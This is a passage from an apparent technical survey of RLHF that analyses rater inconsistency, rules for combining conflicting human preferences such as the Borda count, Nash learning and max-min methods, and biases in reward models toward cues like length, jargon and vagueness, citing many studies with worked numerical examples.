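| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these gaps as constructed preferences that depend on wording. The reactor pair supports this, since the average fell by 15 points when the wording changed. One version mentioned maximising power output, which may have sounded to some people like a legitimate engineering goal. The averages for the app pair were almost identical, although more than a fifth of people gave very different ratings to the two versions. The differences went in both directions and cancelled out, which looks more like random inconsistency than an effect of wording. Nobody rated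 exactly the same prompt twice, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

The raters also rated prompts, not models' outputs. They had to imagine how much harm a helpful answer might do, which is harder than judging an answer they can read.

### Does removing inconsistent raters change the result?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This is their most striking result, but their measure of inconsistency does not use repeated or reworded prompts. It uses the spread of a person's ratings across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy:

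inconsistency = variance within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

A low value means the person gave similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. Suppose one rater gives five prompts about privacy 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and another gives them 30, 50, 60, 70 and 90. The variances are 14 and 400. If random sets of each person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the first rater's inconsistency is 0.014 and the second's is 0.4. But the second rater may be distinguishing between mild and serious invasions of privacy.

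The measure also tends to make people who give high ratings look more consistent, because ratings near the top of the scale have less room to vary. Ratings that average 90 out of 100 can have a variance of at most 900, compared with 2,500 for ratings that average 50. Dividing by a person's overall variance corrects for how widely they use the scale, but not for this limit within a theme. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that unstable judgments are biased towards leniency. The limit on variance could explain at least part of that difference.

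The size of the effect is also unclear. In the paper's simulations, five randomly chosen raters decided each verdict. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. If there were about 150 prompts, 17 changes would be 11%, and only the two counts added together would come close to 18.6%. Some verdicts would change with any random half of the raters, especially on borderline prompts, and the paper doesn't report how many.

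Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarisation gives some reason to doubt that it would. They tried leaving out the raters who agreed with them least, and this did not help their reward model.

### Could better statistics or more data solve the problem?

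One objection to their argument that Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that statistical models can already handle inconsistent people. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry formula scores A about 1.1 points above B, which reasonably represents a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they worry that the formula also treats answers from people who have no preference, or who react to irrelevant wording, as weak preferences. A consistent reaction to wording can give the wrong answer the higher reward, whereas random choices only shrink the gap between the two rewards.

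For the same reason, collecting more data only partly solves the problem. Averaging over many judgments cancels out errors that go in both directions, like those for the app prompts, but not errors that go in the same direction, as they seem to for the reactor prompts.

A simpler explanation is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency also occurs among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the content. But someone can pass a check and still skim the next answer, and the researchers themselves attribute four of the PRISM cases to confusion or careless reading.

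Cost is a weaker objection, since Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest repeating 5 to 8%, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their first rating. The repeats would also show how often people change their answers when the question stays the same, a comparison that the studies of scores and choices lacked.

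Repeated items test whether raters are consistent, but they can't show whether raters understand the question as the developer intended. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass, as will one who always takes it to mean supportive or one who always prefers the more confident answer.

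## How are conflicting judgments combined into one reward?

Raters whose own judgments are consistent can still disagree with each other, and they often choose different answers even with the same instructions. The reward model has to give each answer a single number, so developers need a rule for combining judgments. The standard training method applies one even if developers haven't deliberately chosen it.

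### How often raters agree

The table compares agreement in three early projects and two later collections: *HREF* (2024), an evaluation of how well models follow instructions, and *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time.

| Data | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Two raters | 73% |
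| Ouyang and colleagues, general requests | Two raters | 73% |
| Bai and colleagues, conversations | A researcher and a crowdworker | 63% |
| *HREF*, instructions | One rater and the other raters of the same pair | 67% |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | Raters with one another | 70% |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | Raters with one another | 86% |

The rate also varies by task, from 59.5% to 74.3% across the categories in *HREF*.

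An average agreement rate gives little information about what raters disagree on. Agreement of 73% could mean that all raters agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, in which case the disputed choices contain no information. It could also mean that raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, with a clear majority preferring one answer and a minority consistently wanting the other.

Published agreement figures also depend on how much disagreement the developers removed. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues collected up to five scores per answer and kept the three that agreed most. Along with other quality checks, this raised chance-corrected agreement on helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.79. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the full set of annotations and found agreement of 0.39 on the difference between two answers' scores. In MultiPref, a dataset with four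 raters per pair, agreement was 0.27.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which raters preferred opposite answers, excluding those where nobody had more than a slight preference. These disagreements made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of them and recorded the apparent causes, often more than one per pair.

| Apparent cause | Example of what divided raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
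|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Whether "pretend you are a PostgreSQL server" asks for a description or a role-play | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on choosing a necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Numbered lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | How deeply to explain Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
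| Safety | Whether to list ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to reject a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | A wrong method for a mathematics problem | 14% | 24% |

Most of these disagreements were about taste or what the user wanted. Errors contributed to at most a quarter of them. Length was the most common cause in both datasets, so many raters want shorter answers even though raters prefer longer ones on average. The disputes over safety and refusals are closest to disagreements about values, and they were much more common in MultiPref.

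The table probably understates error. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, and Hosking and colleagues' work shows how easily readers miss a false statement. Zhang and colleagues also left out weak preferences, which removed many of the cases where raters were most likely to be guessing.

Some disagreement comes from asking for a single judgment of several qualities. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of overall preferences, but on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments when asked about the two separately. Two people can agree that one answer is more helpful and the other safer, but still choose differently because they weigh the two qualities differently.

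### What pooling discards

Suppose a model writes two correct answers about removing bicycle pedals. Answer A is brief and full of workshop terms, and answer B explains each term. Experienced cyclists, who make up 60% of raters, slightly prefer A, with a satisfaction of 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B. Beginners, the other 40%, can't follow A, so their satisfaction is 0 for A and 1.0 for B.

If everyone chooses the answer they like better, A wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives A a reward ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher than B's. But average satisfaction is higher with B (0.94) than with A (0.60).

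Training can enlarge the majority's advantage. If the starting model produces A and B equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, a reward lead of 0.41 makes A about 58 times as likely as B. A then makes up 98% of the answers, although only 60% of the judgments favored it, and most beginners get an answer they can't use.

The choices alone can't reveal this problem. If the experienced cyclists strongly preferred A (satisfaction of 1 with A and 0 with B) and the beginners only slightly preferred B (0.9 with A and 1 with B), the votes would be identical, but average satisfaction would be 0.96 with A and 0.40 with B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when the data contain only which answer each person prefers, no method can always rank answers by their average value, even with unlimited comparisons.

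Real raters choose less consistently when they like two answers almost equally, so their choices partly reveal how much they care. Suppose each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with their satisfaction multiplied by 10 as the reward. The experienced cyclists then pick A only 73% of the time, while the beginners almost always pick B. A wins 44% of comparisons, so B gets the higher reward. If the multiplier is 20, people choose more consistently, A wins 53%, and the reward model again gives the worse answer the higher reward.

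Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which removes information about how much raters disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that the resulting reward models scored the two answers almost as far apart when raters were divided as when they agreed. For one model trained on HelpSteer2's five-point scores, the average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 when they strongly preferred different answers. Training on every judgment instead of the majority's narrowed the gaps overall, but they were still similar for divided and agreed pairs.

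### When criteria form a cycle

A single rater can also produce choices that no set of rewards can fit. Suppose a rater scores three answers on three criteria and prefers whichever answer wins on more of them:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A rater may prefer answer A to answer B because A is more accurate and clearer, B to C because B is more accurate and more complete, and C to A because C is clearer and more complete. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the answers equal rewards, as if the rater had no preferences.

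The same table can represent three people, with each column showing one person's scores. Each person has a consistent ranking, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this cycle in the group's preferences the Condorcet paradox.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds such cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers on four criteria, including honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, it selects three answers so that each beats the next on a different criterion. This shows that ordinary answers can form cycles if the deciding criterion changes from pair to pair, but it doesn't show how often people's choices form cycles.

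### Reward learning as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people's choices conflict, standard reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an answer would win against the others. This measure comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

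With only two answers, the Borda count follows the majority. A third can change the result. Suppose answer C tells the user to take the bicycle to a shop. Experienced cyclists rank it last. Beginners rank it below B but above A, which they can't understand. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
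|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now has the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The comparisons with C show that beginners rank A last, while experienced cyclists rank B second. Adding C helps in this case, but it also shows that the reward depends on which other answers are in the data.

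A Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the experienced cyclists all claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win again. A paid crowdworker has little to gain from misreporting, but a group of users who want to change how a chatbot discusses a political issue might benefit from it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that learns from customer feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority and much worse for students who need the money.

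Giving less weight to strong preferences can be an advantage because it keeps a small group with extreme views from having a large influence. When disagreement is random noise that affects every answer in the same way, standard reward learning generally ranks answers by their average value.

### Predicting a range of scores

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of values for each answer. In one version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. The probability that a rater prefers A is then:

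P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 92% of raters will choose A. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts only 64%. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores.

They tested both on the data of Bai and colleagues, where some comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and others asked which was less harmful. A standard reward model was trained on the mixture without information about which question each rater had answered. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, it scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. The new models did slightly worse when answers were ranked by average predicted score, at 30.5% and 32.1%. But when the researchers ranked answers by a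 very low point in the predicted range (the 1st percentile), the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.4% and 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

This approach reduces the influence of answers that some judgments rate very badly, but it also favours answers that offend nobody over ones that many people would love. Someone has to choose how cautious to be. The conflict in the experiment came from two different questions, so the results don't show that the method would handle a conflict between people's values equally well. The formula also treats the values of two answers as independent, although one person's tastes affect both.

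When half of raters love an answer and the other half hate it, a bell curve describes their scores poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids assuming any particular shape for the distribution of scores. Its model turns random noise step by step into a possible score, and repeating this produces a distribution that can have several peaks. The distributions tended to have more peaks when human raters disagreed more. But RLHF with such a model usually averages the sampled scores, which again reduces the disagreement to one number.

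### When everyone agrees and still loses

A reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two basic requirements for a fair vote. The first is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher reward. The second is that if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the rewards should put the answers in that order.

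They studied rewards that are a weighted sum of an answer's features, and proved that Bradley–Terry training can violate both requirements. The reason is that every comparison has to share the same few weights. Their proof starts with three answers that have two features each, which could be detail and politeness:

| Answer | Detail | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |

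Suppose every rater gives politeness a weight of 0.5, but 60% like detail (weight 1) and 40% dislike it (weight −1). The raters who like detail rank three answers a, b, c, and the others rank them c, b, a. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and politeness a weight of zero, although every rater values politeness. If a new answer has a detail level of 1.1, slightly more than b's, and no politeness, everyone prefers b, but the reward model gives the new answer a higher score (0.30) than b (0.27).

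Ge and colleagues add more answers to show that the learned reward can contradict a unanimous preference even when that preference is in the training data. This can't happen with unrestricted rewards, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count. Real reward models fall between these two cases. Their last layer is a weighted sum, but they learn the features it combines, so the theorem doesn't show how often they make this mistake.

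The paper's alternative allows only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect unanimous preferences. Within those limits, it ranks first the answer that wins the most majority votes against the others, then the next, and so on. This meets both requirements. But outside unanimous cases it uses only the winner of each majority vote, so a 51% win counts the same as a 90% win. It therefore loses even more information about how strongly people feel than a Borda count does.

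### How much satisfaction a rule can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much satisfaction users lose under a bad rule, which a pass-or-fail fairness test doesn't show. Its measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average satisfaction to the average that training achieves. If training chooses A in the first pedal example, the ratio is 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6.

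In their model, satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and each user chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula after multiplying their own satisfaction by a number k. A higher k means more consistent choices. If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is about 1.3 when k is 2, and 5 when k is 10. The guarantee gets worse when raters are more consistent, because it is harder to infer from their choices how much they care.

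The proof balances a few people with strong preferences against many with weak ones. Suppose k is 10 and 4.8% of users get a satisfaction of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other answer. The other 95.2% get 0.01 from every other answer and nothing from a. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the data can't show that a gives users five times as much satisfaction on average as any other answer.

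Standard RLHF can do much worse when the KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Suppose most users get 1 from answer c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b, while 3 in 10,000 get 1 from b and nothing from the others. Nearly all the comparisons in the data are against c, but the starting model almost never writes c, so the penalty in effect limits the policy to a and b. Both lose to c almost every time, but with k at 10, b loses slightly less often because a few users prefer it, so it gets the higher reward. The policy learns to write b, although a is worth over 300 times as much to the average user.

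This failure can occur only when the answers people compared differ greatly from those the model tends to write. A developer who trains on public comparisons of other models' answers risks such a mismatch, though rarely one this extreme. Gölz and colleagues don't determine how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the starting model. They also note that Arena's ranking uses the same kind of fit, so the top model isn't necessarily the one that satisfies users most on average.

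### Training against a rival instead of a score

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without a single score. They train a preference model that reads two answers and predicts the share of people who would choose the first. The policy then looks for

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

One approach looks for the policy that does best against its strongest possible opponent. This is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching policies. In practice, the current policy generates one answer and a blend of the current and original policies generates another. A preference model compares the two answers, and the result is the reward.

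When preferences form a cycle, Nash learning varies the answer. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three groups of almost equal size whose preferences form such a cycle. If one group is one percentage point smaller than a third, standard RLHF without a KL penalty always gives the same answer, while Nash learning gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time.

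Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee on distortion, with or without a limit on KL divergence. This guarantee covers the worst case, and another method can do better in other cases. In the bicycle shop's pedal example, A beats each rival 60% of the time, so Nash learning always chooses A, while the Borda count chooses B, which satisfies users more.

The method also doesn't give each answer its own score, so comparing 100 answers in every possible pairing takes 4,950 comparisons, whereas a reward model needs 100 scores. Training may also be unstable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds this possible weakness in a simple version where the policy competes against itself, and adds a step to stabilise it. The evidence that the original method works on language models comes from summarisation, with another language model as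 the judge.

### Protecting the group that does worst

Both Nash learning and the Borda count can leave a minority with answers it dislikes. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead try to raise the satisfaction of whichever group is worst off. Their algorithm first sorts raters into a chosen number of groups, each with its own reward model, by repeatedly assigning each rater to the model that best predicts their choices and retraining each model on its group's choices. It then trains the policy, at each step finding the group with the lowest average reward and adjusting the policy in that group's favour.

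In the pedal example, writing B every time gives experienced cyclists 0.9 and beginners 1. The method would instead write A about 9% of the time, which gives both groups 0.91.

The experiments used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the first was ten times as large. The second figure is worse than chance because the model had learned the majority's preferences, and the minority often preferred the opposite. On one pair of groups, policies trained on the ten-to-one data beat the starting model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min policy beat it 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's.

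These tests suited the method because the raters formed two clear groups and the algorithm was given the number of groups. The method also needs enough judgments from each rater to tell which group they belong to, but many datasets don't record who made each choice.

A deeper problem is that the method compares rewards between groups, even though a reward has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model could change which group looks worst off. Someone has to decide what counts as equal satisfaction, because it can't be worked out from people's choices between answers. Even with a common scale, a small group that dislikes everything could determine what everyone else gets.

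### What are raters for?

These methods fail in different ways, and which failure matters most depends on why the developer asked people for judgments. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, providing evidence, and having authority to decide how the model should behave. Evidence about a fact and evidence about a community's standards call for different ways of combining judgments.

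| Raters' role | Who should judge | What disagreement means | How to combine judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misjudged what the designers want | Majority vote, which the designers may overrule |
| Give evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Someone is wrong | Usually majority vote |
| Give evidence about a community's standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided | Keep the share on each side |
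| Decide with authority | A random, representative sample | People want different things | A fair procedure, such as majority rule, perhaps with protection for minorities |

Majority voting makes sense for facts because independent errors tend to cancel out. If three raters are each independently right 72% of the time, their majority is right 81% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found a smaller gain when they took the most common choice of three raters, with agreement with the researchers rising from 72% to 77%. The raters may have shared some errors, but the researchers' own choices were also inconsistent enough to explain the gap.

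A majority vote is hard to justify when raters' disagreement doesn't come from error. If 60% of people find a joke acceptable and 40% find it offensive, the split is accurate information about their views, and the vote discards it. Dropping the raters who disagree most, as Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2, gives developers cleaner evidence about facts but a distorted picture of a divided community.

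Coyne places the early projects in different rows of the table. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they selected raters partly for agreeing with them. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide the criteria and didn't filter the workers by agreement, which fits the evidence model better. Many research teams mix the roles without saying so. If raters are told to favor "helpful, truthful and harmless" answers but not by whose standard, some will guess what the company wants and others will give their own view. Coyne suggests this could explain part of the low agreement between raters.

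Authority is the hardest role to express as a formula. Majority rule seems fairest when people who lose one vote could win the next. In the pedal example, beginners would lose whenever experienced users slightly preferred technical language, so someone who takes this role seriously might choose a max-min rule or give minorities extra weight.

Coyne recommends splitting feedback by topic and using a different process for each. Designers could decide the model's tone, experts could judge medication doses, a representative sample could report what people find offensive, and a body with public authority could decide how the model handles political controversies. The developer would still need to decide how to weight the resulting rewards. Coyne accepts this but replies that any single reward already contains such weights, usually without anyone having chosen them.

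## What does a reward model change when it learns from ratings?

Even with suitable raters and a fair rule for combining their judgments, the learned reward can differ from what the raters wanted. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, many of them close calls, and then scores answers that nobody has compared. It is a proxy for the ratings, which are themselves a proxy for quality, so it can add errors of its own.

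### Many rewards fit the same choices

A reward is non-identifiable when different reward functions predict the recorded choices equally well. Suppose raters compare answers about bicycle repair, and the answer they choose in every pair is both more accurate and longer. A reward function that measures accuracy fits these choices perfectly, and so does one that measures length. The two functions would rank a short, correct explanation of how to remove the pedals and a long, wrong one in opposite orders, but the data contain no such pair.

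More comparisons help a reward model separate accuracy from length only if they include pairs in which the longer answer isn't the more accurate one. Without such pairs, which feature the model learns to reward depends largely on which is easier to compute from the text. Any model can compute length, but to recognise accurate instructions for fitting bicycle pedals, it must have learned that the left pedal has a reversed thread.

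When raters' choices are noisy, a feature that only weakly predicts them can end up deciding which output is selected. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model finds nothing else that predicts the winner. The best fit then gives the longer answer a slightly higher reward, which accurately predicts how often raters will choose it. But because the longer answer gets the higher reward in every comparison, best-of-n sampling would always select the longest one.

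### Length as the easy cue

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in three datasets. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of answers to open questions, Stack uses votes on a technical forum, and RLCD consists of artificial pairs in which a model was told to make one answer worse. The correlations below are between reward and length among eight outputs for the same prompt.

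| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy with extra training pairs | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80% |
| Correlation with extra training pairs | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

In the human data, the longer answer won only slightly more than half the time, but the reward model's scores depended heavily on length. Each extra training pair contained an answer to the given prompt and an answer to a different prompt, with the first labelled as the winner. On WebGPT, adding these pairs halved the correlation between reward and length but left accuracy almost unchanged, so a developer could not have told the two reward models apart by accuracy alone.

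Singhal and colleagues also tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the gap was large, raters had usually preferred the longer answer. When the model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

Removing the length imbalance from the data did not reliably solve the problem. When the researchers dropped pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation on WebGPT disappeared, but accuracy fell to 52.6%. The model had apparently learned little besides length, although it also had less data to learn from. On RLCD the correlation remained at 0.62.

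They then trained policies on a reward that measured only length, with a target to stop outputs from growing without limit. On WebGPT, an automatic judge preferred these policies' outputs to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for policies trained on the learned reward. The results for the other two datasets were just as close. Any preference the judge had for length can't fully explain this, because choosing the longest of eight outputs from the starting model won only 48% of the time. These were 7-billion-parameter models trained on small public datasets, so the results don't show how heavily larger reward models rely on length.

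### Changing one feature at a time

A longer answer may deserve its higher reward. To separate the effect of a feature from the merit that often comes with it, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built matched pairs of answers. A language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that both versions had been edited similarly. The features were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy, and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four open reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored them.

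On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The correlations should differ somewhat in size, because a reward model always ranks a pair the same way, whereas people's choices are noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. But noise alone would not make one correlation negative and the other positive.

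The averages combine quite different results. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and favoured sycophantic versions slightly less often than people did.

Some of the gap was already present in the reward models' training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of the two answers used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, so the original judgments were more favorable to jargon than those of the people in the experiment. The evidence that the reward models themselves contributed to the gap is stronger for length and vagueness, because these features were related to choices in much the same way in the training data and in the new judgments.

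The human majority's verdicts on single pairs are also not very reliable. The published agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, while three people choosing at random between two answers would all agree 25% of the time. Even an ideal reward model would often contradict such a majority. The totals are more reliable, since a group that preferred the longer version in only a third of pairs clearly tended to prefer the shorter one. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at about 57%, but the researchers made those judgments themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge.

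### Repairing the reward with counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with a few hundred to a thousand new training pairs per feature. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. The original winner stayed the winner, so the new pairs trained the reward model to associate the feature with losing.

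This reduced disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in accuracy on a standard benchmark. Two features account for the improvement:

| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
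| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The method probably didn't help with structure and sycophancy because the reward models had not overvalued them. It teaches a reward model to penalize a feature, but a developer may want the model to ignore the feature or reward it only where it helps. A list suits the steps for removing a pedal but not a letter of condolence, and the new pairs don't teach that distinction.

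The correction worked better on overall tendencies than on single pairs. The average gap between how often the reward models and people favoured a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Noisy verdicts would explain some of the weaker result on single pairs, since no correction can make a reward model reliably match random verdicts. These results cover only the reward models' scores, not whether the correction survives when a policy trains against the reward.

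### What is left without the easy cues

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested what reward models have learned about good writing beyond avoiding obvious faults. They collected 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, from poems to product reviews, and screened out pairs with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies, clear departures from the prompt or large differences in length. This left creativity, style and emotional effect to be judged. Four standard reward models, which output a single number, chose the text people had rated higher only 52.7% of the time on average.

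One of the four models was built for mathematics, but the average without it is still only about 54%. However, one model reached 62.6% on the English pairs, which is well above chance for a sample of 1,200 pairs. Two other models have identical English results in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The screening also did not fully remove length as a cue, since the winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. A reward model that simply favoured longer texts should have benefited from this difference, which makes the low scores more surprising.

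Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the order and the scores differed by at least one point. Each prompt had up to 100 candidate texts, and picking pairs with a clear gap from so many will also pick some texts that the annotators happened to misjudge, so a new panel would probably agree with the labels less often than the original scores suggest.

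The labels can't be mostly noise, because one model correctly predicted 81.8% of them in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It was a generative reward model, but two other generative reward models scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning in text doesn't by itself explain its accuracy.

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors. Other evidence suggests that many are not very good at this. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) gave reward models pairs of answers written by the same language model, one verifiably correct and one wrong. Nine reward models chose the correct answer between 56% and 69% of the time, averaged over five benchmarks. On difficult science questions, the range was 53% to 59%. A simple baseline that appears to judge by verbosity scored 46%, so relying on length does not help a reward model identify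 correct answers.

Later reward models do better on a different test, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues' *RewardBench 2* (2025), where several picked the one accurate answer out of four more than 80% of the time. But some of the wrong answers came from models told to insert subtle errors, which may be easier to spot than mistakes a model makes unprompted. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which tests six dimensions of preference separately, finds that reward models often do poorly at capturing several at once.

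### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from its training. If that accuracy reliably predicted the quality of a policy trained with the reward model, they could choose among reward models without training a policy with each one.

A reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 is a good predictor of its results in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well their chosen answers did on those tests.

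The results were different for reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring from about 50% to 68% on the benchmark mostly led to similar results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they had been built from a different base model than the policy. The policy also performed worse when its training prompts differed from the reward model's. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

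Their tests have right answers, so they measure skill more than how much people like the result. Frick and colleagues instead trained language models with different reward models and had people vote on the outputs on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce language models that did worse in the votes, possibly because developers had tuned their reward models to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues also suspect such tuning, because scores on the old and new benchmarks matched less closely for other developers' models than for their own.

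Experiments with artificial preferences support the same conclusion. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models trained the best policies for relevance, factuality and completeness, although other models, rather than people, judged the results.

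### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Two equally accurate reward models can train a policy at very different speeds, because reinforcement learning depends on more than the order of the scores. Suppose a policy writes a good and a bad answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance of the rewards is 0.16 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound scales with the inverse cube root of this variance, so it is about 12 times higher for the second model.

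Multiplying every reward by 40 would fix this example. A reward model is harder to fix when it distinguishes between answers the policy never produces but gives nearly the same score to the answers the policy does produce. The same reward model can therefore be useful for training one policy and poor for training another.

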